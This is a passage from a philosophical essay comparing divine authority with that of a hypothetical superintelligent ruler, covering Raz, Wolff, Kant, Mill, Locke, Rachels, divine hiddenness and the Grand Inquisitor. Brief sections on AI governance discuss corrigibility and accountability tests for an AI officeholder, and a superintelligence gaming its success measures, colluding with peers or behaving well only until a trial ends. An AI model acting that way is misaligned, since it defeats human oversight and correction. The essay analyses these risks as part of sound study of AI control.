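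This last objection relies on human failings, and God would not decay. But people usually learn what God wants from scriptures, clergy or their own conscience, and a mistake in any of these could mislead them even if God is never wrong. A superintelligence might speak to everyone directly, but people used to obeying it might not notice if its aims changed.

Viehoff also distinguishes a duty to obey experts because of their expertise from the case for appointing them to offices that have authority for some other reason. He thinks wisdom doesn't entitle anyone to office, since a community could honour its wisest member with a prize instead. But voters have some reason to prefer a more reliable candidate. If they choose a wise being, the authority belongs to the office, and the being holds it only because the voters' rules put it there.

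### Refusing to be ruled

The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff defined obedience as doing what someone says because they said so, and he thought nobody could have a right to it. He argued that anyone with free will and reason has a duty to take responsibility for her actions, which includes working out for herself what she ought to do. She may learn from others as a mathematician does, by following the proof, but she may not take their word about her duties as people take an explorer's word about places they have not seen. Since a ruler's authority requires people to act on his word, Wolff concluded that no state has such authority. He thought an American should treat American law as he would treat British law on holiday in Britain, complying only when he has a good reason other than its being the law.

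Wolff's argument does not depend on the ruler being fallible, so it would give a perfect guardian no more authority than a bad king. But Wolff also allowed that it is reasonable to put yourself in a doctor's hands, and even wondered whether, in a complex world, it is ever reasonable not to defer in this way. That makes the duty to decide for yourself look like one consideration among others. Vallicella, in *Notes on Anarchism II*, objects that Wolff would forbid us ever to submit to people morally better than we are. On Wolff's view, wise parents seem to wrong a teenager whenever they overrule her for her own good.

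Raz can say that a woman who works out that the guardian knows better, and obeys for that reason, has taken responsibility for her choice. Gur, in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, argues that even if this reply works, it balances authority against autonomy without removing the tension between them. That seems right, because *v* still counts against deferring even when deferring is better overall.

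In *Theory and Practice* (1793), Kant rejected the wise and kindly ruler more directly. He called a government that treats its people as a father treats his children, and decides how they ought to be happy, "the greatest conceivable despotism", partly because people disagree too much about happiness for any common law to rest on it. A guardian that knew what would make each person happy could avoid this problem by making a separate rule for everyone. But Kant also objects that such subjects have no rights at all, because they depend on the ruler's judgement and goodwill, even if his judgement is perfect. Nor can people sign their rights away, since no contract can make a man stop being his own master and become "like a domestic animal", and Kant would presumably have rejected Wozniak's wish to be the family pet for the same reason.

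Kant offers rebels less support than this suggests. He also thought that people must obey a law they expect to make them unhappy, so long as a whole people could possibly have agreed to it. His objection is therefore to the guardian's aim of making people happy in its own way. It applies less clearly to a wise ruler that only protected each person's freedom from interference by others, although Kant did hold that one individual's will cannot make law for a commonwealth.

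Mill reached a similar limit for different reasons. In *On Liberty*, he wrote that a man's own good "is not a sufficient warrant" for forcing him to do anything. His best-known argument is that people care most about their own lives and know them best, so society will probably get it wrong when it interferes in someone's private conduct. This argument fails against a guardian that knows you better than you know yourself. His other argument is that people develop judgement and character only by making choices, much as they develop muscles by using them. In *Considerations on Representative Government*, he imagined a good despot of "superhuman mental activity" who managed everything for his people, and asked what sort of human beings could grow up under him. This second argument still applies to a guardian that knows you better than you do, although a perfect guardian could agree with it and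 let people practise making choices.

Mill excluded children from his principle, and also whole peoples he considered too backward to benefit from free discussion. He thought despotism over such peoples was legitimate if it really improved them. He worked for the East India Company, and the exception suited its rule in India. A superintelligence could make the same excuse for ruling us, since the difference between Mill and the people he called barbarians might look very small to it. Under Mill's exception, it would at least have to educate us until we no longer needed its rule.

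### Rulers whom nobody can follow

The American political scientist Robert Dahl wrote what Rost (2026) calls the most sustained modern critique of guardianship in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*. Dahl argued that guardians would need more knowledge and virtue than anyone could realistically have, and that no identifiable group has ever shown that much of either. This reply to Plato depends more on human weakness than any other. Rost observes that a superintelligence might know enough to meet Dahl's standard, and the deeper objections would then have to stand without his argument about knowledge. Dahl's doubt about virtue would remain, as Bostrom's paperclip machine illustrates.

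Rost tests whether a superintelligence could hold even a limited public office. In his imagined case, it deals only with a set task, such as checking whether countries keep to a treaty. Human institutions decide everything else, can suspend or dissolve its role, and must renew its mandate from time to time. He also assumes that it tries to do its job. He draws six requirements from political theory and AI safety research:

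| Requirement | What it asks | Rost's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens understand and assess the reasons for its decisions? | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | Does it have to explain itself and face penalties? | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | Can people contest and control its power? | Fails, and needs new theory |
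| Subsidiarity | Does it decide only what lower levels of government cannot? | Fails, but better design might help |
| Resilience | Can society cope if it breaks down? | Fails, but better design might help |

It fails on subsidiarity because a ruler that is better at nearly everything can always make a case for taking on more. Legislatures might sensibly give such a ruler one extra task at a time, each by a proper vote, until little was left for them to do, just as a person might defer to it on a hundred choices one by one.

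Rost's main claim is that theories of government assume rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds, a condition he calls cognitive comparability. A judge's 200-page opinion may be hard to read, but a diligent reader can follow it. Legislators can replace the head of a central bank whose reasoning they find obscure, because they can still see whether inflation is on target. So one check can fail while others still work. Rost argues that if nobody can understand the ruler, these checks fail together, because people can no longer assess its reasons, judge its performance or contest its decisions.

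Much depends on why people can't understand a superintelligence's reasoning. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a program that predicted whether offenders would commit further crimes, although its maker kept the method secret. The court required warnings about the program's limits and did not allow it to determine a sentence. That kind of opacity can be fixed, at least in principle. Rost worries about reasoning that no human could follow even with full access to it. He admits that if superintelligent reasoning turned out to be merely opaque, the failure of legitimacy would become an engineering problem.

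He also faces the objection that requirements taken from democratic theory were bound to rule out a superintelligence. He answers that they are not rigged, because they give mixed results for courts, central banks and the European Union. That is a fair answer, but he treats failure on any one requirement as decisive while conceding that real institutions do not meet all six perfectly. He is less convincing when he says the problem has gone unexamined because rulers and ruled have always had comparable minds. That may be true of political theory, but theologians have spent centuries asking what people owe a ruler whose reasons they cannot grasp.

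### Checking a record you cannot follow

Raz holds that someone can be an authority only if its subjects can know that it meets his conditions. Otherwise their belief in it is haphazard, even if true. They needn't understand its reasoning if they can see that obeying it works. So even on the theory most favourable to wise rulers, a perfect guardian has no authority over people who have no reliable way of telling that it deserves authority.

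People can judge the guardian by results they can see for themselves, such as whether its bridges stand and its patients recover. A ruler that has changed everything is harder to judge, because nobody knows what would have happened without it. Rost adds that a superintelligence could foresee how people would measure its success and shape the measurements. People might need its help even to tell whether they were measuring the right things.

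A partial remedy would be to let the guardian direct some towns, chosen by lot, and compare them with the others after ten years. This would supply the missing comparison, but a guardian with bad aims could behave well until the trial ended. Asking it to write down predictions would test its knowledge better than its goodness, and a powerful enough guardian could make them come true.

Viehoff describes a subtler check that works between people. Suppose you often disagree with a friend when you have to decide quickly, but come to agree with her after you have had time to think. You then have good evidence that her quick judgement is better than yours, even in moral matters. The check fails if she has been influencing you in the meantime. A guardian that controls what you read and whom you meet, or that can out-argue you, could get you to agree with anything, so your later agreement would not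 be evidence of who was right.

Rost suggests using several superintelligences to check one another, and limiting them to areas where people can judge the outcome. The second suggestion is safer, because people who couldn't follow one such machine would also struggle to tell whether several were colluding. It also fits Raz's theory that authority extends only as far as people can know that it serves them. A guardian could earn the right to set drug doses this way without gaining the right to choose anyone's religion.

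People may reject a ruler with an excellent record or welcome one with no right to rule. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of public acceptance, and recommends published rules, plain-language reasons for important decisions and impartial review of contested ones. These measures would also help people keep a check on the AI, provided that it gave its real reasons and someone else reviewed the contested decisions.

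The guardian could also teach people to judge it better. In medicine or engineering, they might learn to check its work without being able to do that work themselves. But if Viehoff is right that judging a moral expert takes the same skill as judging moral questions, people who learned to check the guardian's moral record would also learn to judge moral questions without it.

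## Does making us give God a right to obedience?

God has a claim on people that no expert could have, because God made them. The English philosopher John Locke thought this was enough to make God their ruler: "He is King because he is indeed Maker of us all." But most believers also think that God is all-powerful, generous and perfectly good, and they disagree about which of these facts gives God a right to obedience. The answer also matters for parents, who make people too, and for a superintelligence, which might be very generous to people without having made any of them.

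### Power that nobody can resist

Thomas Hobbes argued in 1651 that God's right to rule and punish people comes from God's "irresistible power", not from creation or gratitude. His argument begins in a world without governments, where everyone has a right to everything, including a right to rule everyone else. Nobody is strong enough to enforce that right, so people who insist on it end up at war, and they do better to give it up and agree on a ruler. A being whom nobody could resist would never have had a reason to give it up, so God still has it.

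Hobbes's argument relies on a weak sense of "right", in which having a right to do something means only that you do no wrong by doing it. If two people see a coin on the pavement, each has a right to pick it up, but neither has to let the other take it. If God's right is of this kind, God does no wrong by ruling us, but we would do no wrong by escaping if we could. Hobbes adds that we must obey because we are too weak to do anything else, which is also why Wolff's victim hands his wallet to a thief with a gun. By this argument, a superintelligence would gain the same right as God once it became unstoppable.

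The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz rejected this kind of argument because, if power justified rule, it would justify the rule of tyrants and even of the devil (Jorati 2019, *Leibniz on Slavery and the Ownership of Human Beings*). He also attacked the related view that whatever God wills is just because God wills it. In *Meditação sobre a noção comum de justiça* (a Portuguese translation of an essay he left unfinished in about 1703), he asks why we would praise God's justice if calling an act just added nothing to saying that God did it. He says that offering your will in place of a reason is the tyrant's motto, and that a God whose right rested on will alone would be hard to tell from the devil.

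Leibniz pointed out that if will and power were enough to give God a right to rule, a cruel God would have the same right. He held that justice, like arithmetic, does not depend on God's will, so the word means the same thing whether we apply it to God or to a human judge. Adams (2014) notes that Leibniz still did not expect God to follow the Golden Rule, which suits dealings between equals.

### Makers and owners

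In *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke says that people belong to God because God made them: "they are his property, whose workmanship they are". They are made to last during God's pleasure and "not one another's". For Locke, God's ownership is therefore also the reason people may not destroy one another. A believer can find this liberating, because someone who belongs to God cannot belong to a king or a slaveholder. Locke also said that people own themselves, which seems to contradict God's ownership of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke's Political Philosophy* reports Adam Seagrave's suggestion that God owns humanity as a whole, while individuals own themselves.

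If making something were enough to own it, parents would own their children. Sir Robert Filmer, the royalist whom Locke set out to refute, believed something close to this: fathers originally had absolute power over their children, and kings had inherited that power from Adam. Locke replied that parents do not really give their children life, since they do not know how to put a living body together. Robert Nozick thought this was a bad argument, because Locke allows a man to own a tree he has planted and watered, even though the man does not know how to put a tree together either.

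Franklin-Hall (2012), in *Creation and Authority*, argues that Nozick missed a distinction between producing and creating. Farmers and parents are producers. They work with materials that already have a nature, and they get whatever rights the moral law gives them. A creator makes a thing from nothing and decides what kind of thing it is and what it is for. In Locke's view, these decisions also determine how the moral law applies to it, so farmers can own trees, which God meant for people to use, but parents cannot own their children, because God made people as one another's equals.

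This makes Locke more consistent, but it bases God's right on having decided what people are for, rather than on having done the work of making them, as a potter's right is. That may not be enough either. Suppose a breeder produces a sheepdog that can talk, and the dog asks why it has to herd sheep. "Because I bred you for it" explains why the dog is good at herding, and perhaps why it enjoys it, but not why it owes the breeder any work. Locke could say that the breeder is only another producer and that the dog should ask God. But if God answers, "Because I created you for it", the dog can still ask why it owes God the work.

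People can have grounds to complain when their maker cuts their lives short, even if they would have had no life without that maker. Franklin-Hall grants that a person may have no complaint about an illness she was born with, if she could not have existed without it. But a maker who kills a woman at thirty, when she would otherwise have lived to eighty, takes fifty years from someone who already exists. Locke himself observed that giving someone a thing does not always entitle you to take it back.

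Even if God does not own us, we may owe God something for making us. But both Locke and the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius thought that grown children owe their parents honour and gratitude, and no longer obedience. Grotius held that small children need an adult to reason for them, older children who still live at home must obey in matters that affect the household, and children who have moved out are their own masters. A believer could answer that we never leave God's household. On Grotius's scheme, this would give God authority only over what affects the household, so the believer would also have to claim that everything we do affects it.

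A stranger who pulls you out of a river deserves your thanks, and your help if he ever needs it, but he has no right to choose your career. God needs no help, so obedience may be the only thing we can give in return. That would make it a fitting gift, but a benefactor who demands a particular gift is treating the favour as a trade. Locke denied that anyone may use another person's desperate need to make him a vassal, and thought that charity should make people independent. By that standard, a superintelligence that cured our diseases would have no right to demand our obedience in return.

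### Goodness and commands

Leibniz thought God's right to rule comes from God's perfect goodness. In a letter of 1700 quoted by Jorati, Leibniz wrote that "government naturally belongs to the best". This explains why the devil could never acquire such a right, however strong he became. It also limits what God may do because, on Jorati's reading, Leibniz thought all rational creatures have a right to just treatment, even from God.

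Estlund's question to the experts, "what makes you boss?", applies equally to the virtuous. Being the kindest woman in a village does not make someone its mayor or entitle her to give orders. God's goodness removes one of the best reasons for refusing anyone authority, which is that they might abuse it, but we still need a reason for God to have authority.

Divine command theory tries to establish God's right to obedience by making his authority part of morality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Command Theory*, all versions hold that moral obligation ultimately depends on God. Robert Adams defended a careful version in which an action's wrongness consists in its going against the commands of a loving God. He compared this claim to the discovery that water is H2O. Just as people could recognise water before anyone knew any chemistry, atheists can recognise wrongness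 without believing in God. Requiring that God be loving addresses Leibniz's worry, because a being that ordered torture for fun would not be loving, so its orders would create no obligations.

The American philosopher Philip Quinn held that God's commands cause our obligations. In a review of Quinn's collected papers, *Essays in the Philosophy of Religion*, Roberts thinks the most troubling objection is that some duties, such as the duty not to torture people for no reason, seem to hold whatever anyone commands. Quinn replied that he could either deny that any duty holds in this way or allow that some duties do not depend on God's commands. The second reply is much easier to believe, but it means that God's commands explain only part of morality.

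If Adams is right, God's commands bind us because an obligation simply is what a loving God commands. But someone who doubts that she must obey God will want to know why these commands have such force, and telling her that God has also commanded obedience would not help. Adams answers that obligations arise within relationships, and that a relationship with a perfectly good God is supremely worth having, much as a friend's requests matter to us because the friendship does. Of these theories, this may be the closest to how many believers see their own obedience. But people did not choose to be God's creatures, whereas friends normally choose each other.

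### Authority by submission

Mark Murphy (2018), though a theist, rejects what he calls the authority thesis in *An Essay on Divine Authority*. This is the view that if God exists, people must be obligated to obey God. By Murphy's definition, God has authority over a person if God's telling her to do something is itself at least part of a decisive reason for her to do it. None of God's perfections seems to guarantee that God has such authority.

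Because God knows everything and is perfectly good, a command from God is excellent evidence that we have good reason to do as it says. But the reason may have been there before God spoke. God's power can also give people new reasons. A coming flood gives Noah a reason to build a boat, but he would have that reason even if he had worked out for himself that the flood was coming. God could also threaten people or offer them rewards, as human rulers do. In each case, the reason comes from the flood, the punishment or the reward, not from the command.

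If authority were one of God's perfections in its own right, God would have it just by being God, and it would need no other basis. But authority over people is a relation to them, and it is hard to see why God would be less perfect for lacking it over those who had not agreed to it, just as a perfect surgeon is no less perfect because some people are not her patients.

Murphy's own solution is that people come under God's authority by submitting to it. Similarly, a young woman would do well to follow the advice of a wise and holy abbess, but she owes the abbess obedience only after taking her vows as a nun. Murphy argues that submitting to God is reasonable. On this view, God has authority "loosely speaking" over everyone, because everyone has good reason to do what God says, but strictly speaking only over those who have submitted. A person who refuses to submit may be making a terrible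 mistake, but she is not violating an existing duty to obey.

A man who has never thought about God has fewer duties to God than a devout woman does, just as someone who has made no promise cannot break one. This may seem strange, but he still has all his duties to other people and every reason to follow God's guidance. Kant's claim that no contract can make a man stop being his own master raises a more serious difficulty. If Kant is right, people either cannot submit to God or remain more independent when they do than the word "submission" suggests.

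### Can anyone deserve worship?

James Rachels argued that submission to God is not even permissible, and that this shows there is no God. Rachels, in *God and Moral Autonomy*, which revises a paper he published in 1971, compares worship to the ceremony that makes someone an English prince. The prince kneels and swears to be the queen's "liege man". She might just as well break an egg into his palm, Rachels says, because what counts is that he takes on a role and its duties. Worshippers likewise take on the role of God's children, which comes before every other role they have. "God" is also a title, like "president", and to give a being that title is to grant it an unlimited claim on your obedience. Rachels then argues:

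1. If any being is God, it must be a fitting object of worship.
2. No being could be a fitting object of worship, because worship requires people to give up their role as autonomous moral agents.
3. So no being is God.

According to Rachels, autonomous moral agents may take advice, and may even follow it blindly when they are ignorant or short of time. But they cannot generally live by following advice blindly, or abandon their own best judgement when they are reasonably confident of it.

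Quinn (1975), in *Religious Obedience and Moral Autonomy*, tries to show that this argument fails. God might give no commands at all, or only commands that agree with the worshipper's conscience, so a worshipper need not lose her autonomy. Rachels thinks this is just good luck, because the worshipper has still committed herself to giving up her autonomy if God demands it. Quinn answers that a morally perfect being could not demand just anything.

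Rachels also points out that we cannot tell whether a being is perfectly good, and so whether it is God, without judging for ourselves whether its commands are right. Quinn can agree because, as Roberts explains, Quinn distinguishes conditions on obeying God from conditions on believing that a command came from God. A soldier who will obey any order from his general can still check that the general signed it. Similarly, a worshipper who will obey any command from God can still refuse to believe that God has ordered a murder.

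Sometimes, though, she may have good evidence for the command and also be convinced that the act is wrong. Quinn allows her to conclude either that the command is not God's or that her conscience is mistaken. Suppose that her evidence, taken separately, makes her 95% sure that the command is God's and 99% sure that the act is wrong, and that the two bodies of evidence are independent. A good God never commands wrong acts, so both cannot be true. That leaves three possibilities:

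| | Weight before comparing | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| God's command, and the act is right | 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095 | 16% |
| Not God's command, and the act is wrong | 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0495 | 83% |
| Not God's command, but the act is right | 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 | 1% |

She should now think the command is very likely not God's. If she had instead been 99% sure of the command and only 95% sure of her conscience, she should revise her moral view. She uses her own judgement in both cases, so Quinn can say that she remains autonomous even when she decides to obey.

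Even if God never commands what a sound conscience forbids, obedience adds something where conscience leaves the matter open. When a believer's conscience already tells her to keep a promise, and she would have kept it anyway, she is not obeying God in Wolff's sense of doing something because God said so. But conscience alone does not tell anyone which day to rest or which month to fast. If God commands a particular day or month, the believer who keeps it is obeying in Wolff's sense, and she gives up no moral judgement, because she had none on the matter. The same is true of a driver who keeps to the left because the law requires it. A command can also add something by persuading a believer that her conscience was wrong, as in the second version of the example.

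Some theologians would give obedience a larger role, arguing that sin has corrupted our consciences and so we should trust God instead. Rachels replies that even people who believe this must make at least one moral judgement themselves, which is that whatever this being commands is right. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks we can do without moral judgement altogether, but it is less effective against someone who thinks this one judgement is more reliable than all the others, as a man with poor eyesight may be right to trust his guide.

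Frederick Choo, a more recent defender of worship, compares the worshipper to people who defer to doctors, mechanics and judges without losing their autonomy. Ruloff (2025), in *Moral Autonomy and Unconditional Submission to God*, objects that a patient can always ask her doctor for an explanation, while someone who has submitted unconditionally cannot ask God for one. This difference is important, but it counts only against worship that allows no questions. In Genesis, Abraham bargains God down from fifty to ten as the number of righteous men needed to save Sodom. Rachels thinks Abraham knew he was overstepping, but God agrees to each lower number.

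Jeffrie Murphy (not the Murphy who wrote about submission) makes a more basic objection. He thinks autonomy means responding to the best moral reasons available, and that Rachels assumes God's commands could not be among them. If he is right, Rachels has not shown that nobody could deserve worship. We would still need to explain why a command from God is one of those reasons. The most promising answers appeal to God's goodness or to our own agreement, not to God having made us.

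### Parents, simulators and machines

Parents have authority over small children, but not because they made them. Locke thought that a man who takes in an abandoned child has as much authority over it as a natural father has over his own, and that a father who stops caring for his child loses that authority. For Locke, parents hold their authority for the child's good, and only until the child can manage without them. If God's authority were like this, it would depend on God's care for us and would shrink as we grew up.

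Beings who built us, or who run our world as a computation, would have much of God's power over us. By Hobbes's argument, they would have a right to rule us for as long as we could not resist them. Locke's argument is harder to apply to them. Human parents are producers rather than creators because they do not design a child's nature, but these beings might have designed ours. Franklin-Hall asks in a note whether people would gain the rights of a creator if they designed a rational being through AI or bioengineering. Locke might have answered that these people are themselves God's work, so whatever they make is God's as well.

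Locke also had an answer that does not depend on who made whom. He thought that a monkey able to reason about general ideas would be subject to the moral law and, in that sense, a man. He denied that clever people have a right to rule simple ones, because nearly all adults can understand the moral law well enough to live by it. By this standard, people in a simulation would be the moral equals of its operators, even if the operators were far more intelligent.

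Whether we owed these beings gratitude would depend on why they made us. Someone who started our world to test a weather model would have benefited us only by accident. Under Adams's theory, such a person's commands would have no moral force, because the theory requires a loving God. We could still submit to our simulators, as Mark Murphy thinks people can submit to God, but it would hardly be reasonable without knowing anything about their character.

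If people built a superintelligence, we would be the makers, so any right to obedience that came from making someone would be ours. But people who reject that argument in God's case cannot easily rely on it in their own. If a superintelligence could understand the moral law, the fact that we built it would not be enough to give it a duty to obey us. We might have better reasons to control it, such as our own safety, but those would apply just as well to a superintelligence that somebody else had built.

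## Could God hold all power and still leave people free?

Even a God with a right to obedience might want people to obey freely. Theists commonly say that God therefore holds back by letting people choose, staying partly hidden so that the choice is real, and making promises that limit what God will do to them.

The free will defence, usually a reply to the problem of evil, holds that God permits wrongdoing because people could not otherwise choose freely between right and wrong. It also implies that God has given up some control. If a choice is free only when nothing settles it beforehand, even an all-powerful being cannot make you freely tell the truth, because making you do it would settle the choice beforehand. God can decide whether you have the choice but not what you choose. Some theists disagree because they think God can cause a choice that is still free.

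The philosopher Michael Murray sees no reason why God could not have made people who choose freely but are incapable of evil. He thinks God wanted people to have "morally significant freedom", the ability to choose freely between good and evil, because they need it to form characters they are responsible for. But a slave has this ability too, so a person can have it and still be under a master's power.

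### Why God might hide

God could give people this freedom and then frighten them out of using it. In *The Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant asked what would happen if we could prove God's existence as conclusively as we would like. "God and eternity with their awful majesty" would always be before our eyes, and people would break the moral law far less often. But Kant thought that most of their good actions would come from fear, a few from hope and none from duty, so the actions would lose their moral worth. He compared people in this state to puppets that make all the right gestures, though there is "no life in the figures".

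The English philosopher John Hick called the necessary gap between people and God "epistemic distance". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Hiddenness Argument against God's Existence*, Hick thought that people have to begin imperfect and become virtuous through moral effort before they can enjoy the deepest relationship with God. He thought they would have no genuine moral choices if God were too obvious.

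Murray's version depends on an account of coercion that *Divine Hiddenness and Inculpable Ignorance* (Lovering, 2004) describes and then attacks. If a robber puts a gun to your back and demands your money, you could refuse, but the threat creates a desire so compelling that you cannot reasonably do anything except pay. Murray thinks a plain view of heaven and hell would coerce at least some people in the same way.

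A lecture from Biblical eLearning lists three factors that affect how far a threat coerces someone. The first is the threat's strength, or how bad the victim thinks the harm would be. The second is its imminence, which can mean how likely the harm is, how soon it would come, or how clear the threat is. The third is what Murray calls wantonness, the victim's disregard for his own well-being when threatened. Hell is about as strong a threat as there could be, and God could hardly make people more reckless without interfering with the characters they are supposed to form for themselves. Murray concludes that God keeps the threat unclear by leaving his own existence in doubt.

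But doubt is weak protection against a threat that strong. Suppose a man would gain 100 units of well-being from a wrong act and lose 1,000,000 if punished. If he weighs the punishment by its probability, the act is worth the risk only if that probability is below one in 10,000. An agnostic who sees a 50% chance of punishment faces an expected loss of 500,000, so he is still coerced. If the punishment is infinitely bad, he is coerced unless he is certain he will escape it. God's hiding therefore frees only people who give too little weight to uncertain dangers. Most of us do, but God could free everyone by threatening less. If the man would lose only 50 units, he would have a real choice even if he were sure of being punished.

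Kant's worry would remain, because people might still do right only to avoid the smaller punishment. Olsen (2016), in *Examining Objections to the Problem of Divine Hiddenness*, doubts that certainty about God would have this effect. He has always known that his father exists, and his father's authority did not stop him from learning to value kindness and honesty for themselves. People also know that the police exist and still break the speed limit. Olsen suggests that people may need to be uncertain about rewards, but not about God's existence. If God gave Olsen $100 every time he visited sick children, Olsen would soon be visiting them for the money.

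Later in the same book, Kant describes a man who is pressed by powerful people to join in slandering Anne Boleyn, whom Henry VIII has accused. His friends desert him, his relatives threaten to disinherit him and the king threatens his life, but he refuses. Kant says that the man's virtue is worth so much because he sacrifices so much for it. The king's threats, though, push him away from his duty, whereas threats from a God whose existence was obvious would push him towards it. If everyone knew that God would repay them, nobody could show that they would do right even if they lost by it. The philosopher Andrew Cullison similarly argues that people who die to save others can give up everything only if they have some doubt that God will compensate them in an afterlife.

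These arguments support some distance between people and God, but perhaps not as much as there is. In *God's Hiddenness and the Possibility of Moral Action* (2001), Robert McKim finds it plausible that an intimate and lasting relationship with God would reduce our moral autonomy, but much less plausible that somewhat more evidence of God than we have now would do us moral harm.

### Would a loving God hide?

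The philosopher J. L. Schellenberg takes God's hiddenness as evidence that there is no God. A perfectly loving God, he argues, would always be open to a conscious relationship with anyone capable of one and not resisting it. Nobody can have such a relationship without believing that God exists, so if God existed, all such people would believe, but some do not.

Appealing to freedom does not easily answer him, because his argument already lets people reject God. He asks only that they be able to have a relationship with God just by trying. Murray could reply that some of them would then accept out of terror, which is a poor basis for love. But a loving God could reveal his love without making the threat of eternal punishment obvious.

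Cullison denies that a relationship requires belief that the other person exists. He imagines that Bob falls in love with Julie online and then learns that computer programs can imitate people perfectly. Bob no longer believes that Julie exists, but he hopes she does and keeps writing to her, and she turns out to be real. The example may show that a doubter who prays can have a relationship with God, but it does little to show that someone who has never heard of God can have one.

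A wish to protect freedom also does not easily explain why belief in God varies so much between countries. Stephen Maitzen, another critic, observes that about 95% of people in Saudi Arabia believe in God, compared with at most 5% in Thailand. He offers this as evidence against a God who loves everyone equally. If doubt protects people from coercion, God would also seem to protect a much larger share of Thais than of Saudis.

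Lovering objects that God's hiding can destroy the ability that Murray wants to protect. Some people lose their belief in God through no fault of their own and conclude that nothing is right or wrong. They may still help their neighbours, but they don't intend to do good, because they don't think there is any good to do. Lovering thinks people form a moral character only by intending to do right or wrong, so these people cannot form one. He is probably right about them, but few unbelievers go that far, and most people feel in their conscience that cruelty is wrong, whatever they think about God. Murray also claims only that *some* people would lose their freedom if God were obvious. Lovering's objection shows that God's hiding harms some people too, but not that it harms more people than God's being obvious would.

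God would have just as much power over people while hidden. Kirk Lougheed suggests that if God exists but hides, people can still experience many of the goods that anti-theists want, such as privacy and independence. But a woman whose landlord secretly reads her letters also feels she has privacy. For Pettit, people under a hidden ruler are unfree and do not know it. God's hiddenness might therefore prevent coercion without reducing domination.

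### The Grand Inquisitor

In Fyodor Dostoevsky's novel *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880), Ivan Karamazov tells his brother Alyosha a story in which God's mistake was to leave people free. Jesus returns to earth in Seville during the Inquisition. The Grand Inquisitor, a cardinal of almost ninety, has Jesus arrested and visits him in his cell at night to explain why he must not interfere with the Church's work.

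The Inquisitor's complaint is about the three temptations in the Gospels. The devil invited Jesus to turn stones into bread, to throw himself from the temple so that angels would catch him, and to accept all the kingdoms of the world. Jesus could have won everyone's obedience by feeding them, astonishing them or ruling them. The Inquisitor says he refused because he would not "enslave man by a miracle". Kant and Murray would approve, but the Inquisitor thinks the refusal was cruel, because only a few strong people can bear such freedom. The rest suffer from it and want above all to hand it over to someone. The Church has therefore taken charge of them, using "miracle, mystery and authority". It feeds them, lets them sin a little, and takes the guilt on itself.

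Part of this is a good argument about fairness. If God hides so that people can become virtuous by their own efforts, those who fail suffer for the sake of an opportunity that mainly benefits those who succeed. A God who loves the weak as much as the strong would have to give the weak something in return. Many believers would say that God does so through forgiveness, which the Inquisitor hardly mentions.

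The Inquisitor's claim that people want to be rid of their freedom is weaker. Bartling, Fehr and Herz found that most people would pay to keep control of a decision, although we can learn little from bets for small sums about the burden of guilt or the fear of hell. The Inquisitor's secrecy also counts against his claim. He hides from his subjects that he no longer believes in the heaven he promises them. If they wanted a master more than anything else, he could tell them the truth.

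Jesus says nothing throughout, then kisses the old man, who opens the door and tells him never to come back. Alyosha protests that Ivan's poem praises Jesus, though Ivan meant it to blame Jesus.

### Can God's hands be tied?

In Genesis, God promises Noah and every living creature never to destroy the earth by flood again, and makes the rainbow a sign of the promise. This covenant does more than restraint alone, because God would break his word if he sent another such flood. A king who has always left your village in peace could burn it tomorrow without breaking his word, unless he had promised not to.

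Medieval theologians distinguished God's absolute power, which covers everything God could do without contradiction, from God's ordained power, which covers what God can do given what God has decided. For example, God could flood the earth again by absolute power but not by ordained power. William of Ockham insisted that God does not have two powers, and that "absolute power" only describes what God might have decided instead. John Duns Scotus, writing a little earlier, compared God to a ruler who can act within the law or step outside it and make a new one, which makes absolute power look much more like something God could still use. The St Andrews Encyclopaedia of Theology argues that the scholastic picture of a God free to act on creation undermined belief in a natural, eternal social order and opened the way for the modern idea of sovereignty.

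Pettit's complaint about kind masters still applies if God can drop the restraint at will. A master who decides never to use the whip may change his mind the next day, and the slave has no say in either decision.

A promise is much more reliable when it comes from a being that cannot lie. The New Testament's Letter to the Hebrews says that it is impossible for God to lie, so God's promise needs no court or army to enforce it. Two philosophers offer ways to reconcile this inability with God being all-powerful. Mawson argues in *Freedom, human and divine* that being unable to be less than perfectly good takes nothing away from God's freedom or power, although it would reduce ours. Byerly, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that God has the power to act wrongly but necessarily never wills to use it. On either view, people could rely on God's promise completely.

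People could already rely on God's goodness, but a promise also lets them know what God will do, which they may not be able to infer from that goodness if God's reasons are beyond them. A promise also gives them some control. If you promise to lend a friend your car on Saturday, only she can release you from the promise. In the same way, someone to whom God has made a promise has a say over one use of God's power, and God cannot take that say away without breaking the promise. This is the closest an all-powerful God comes to meeting Pettit's standard.

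A divine promise can still fall short of making people free in Pettit's sense, because God chooses what to promise. The covenant with Noah rules out another worldwide flood but leaves God free to interfere with anybody's work, marriage or opinions. To leave people free in Pettit's sense, God would have to promise not to interfere with their basic liberties except on terms that they had set, and the best-known biblical covenants contain no such promise. Promising also conflicts with hiding. Murray's God protects people by leaving them unsure that God exists, but a promise reassures only those who are confident that God made it. A God who wanted to protect people in both ways would have to compromise, perhaps by giving them enough evidence to trust the promise without terrifying them.

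Some theologians solve the problem by denying that God has all the power. Gier (1991), in *Three Types of Divine Power*, argues that we should start from human freedom rather than from God's authority. His article appeared in a journal of process theology, which holds that God persuades creatures but cannot compel them. Such a God would not dominate anyone by force and would not need to hold back any power to leave people free. But this God also could not guarantee justice in the end, and for many believers that guarantee is one of the main reasons to want a God.

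### The oven of Akhnai

Even a binding promise or law needs interpreting, and its interpreters have considerable power over what it requires. The Talmud, the central text of rabbinic Judaism, tells a story in which God disagrees with such interpreters.

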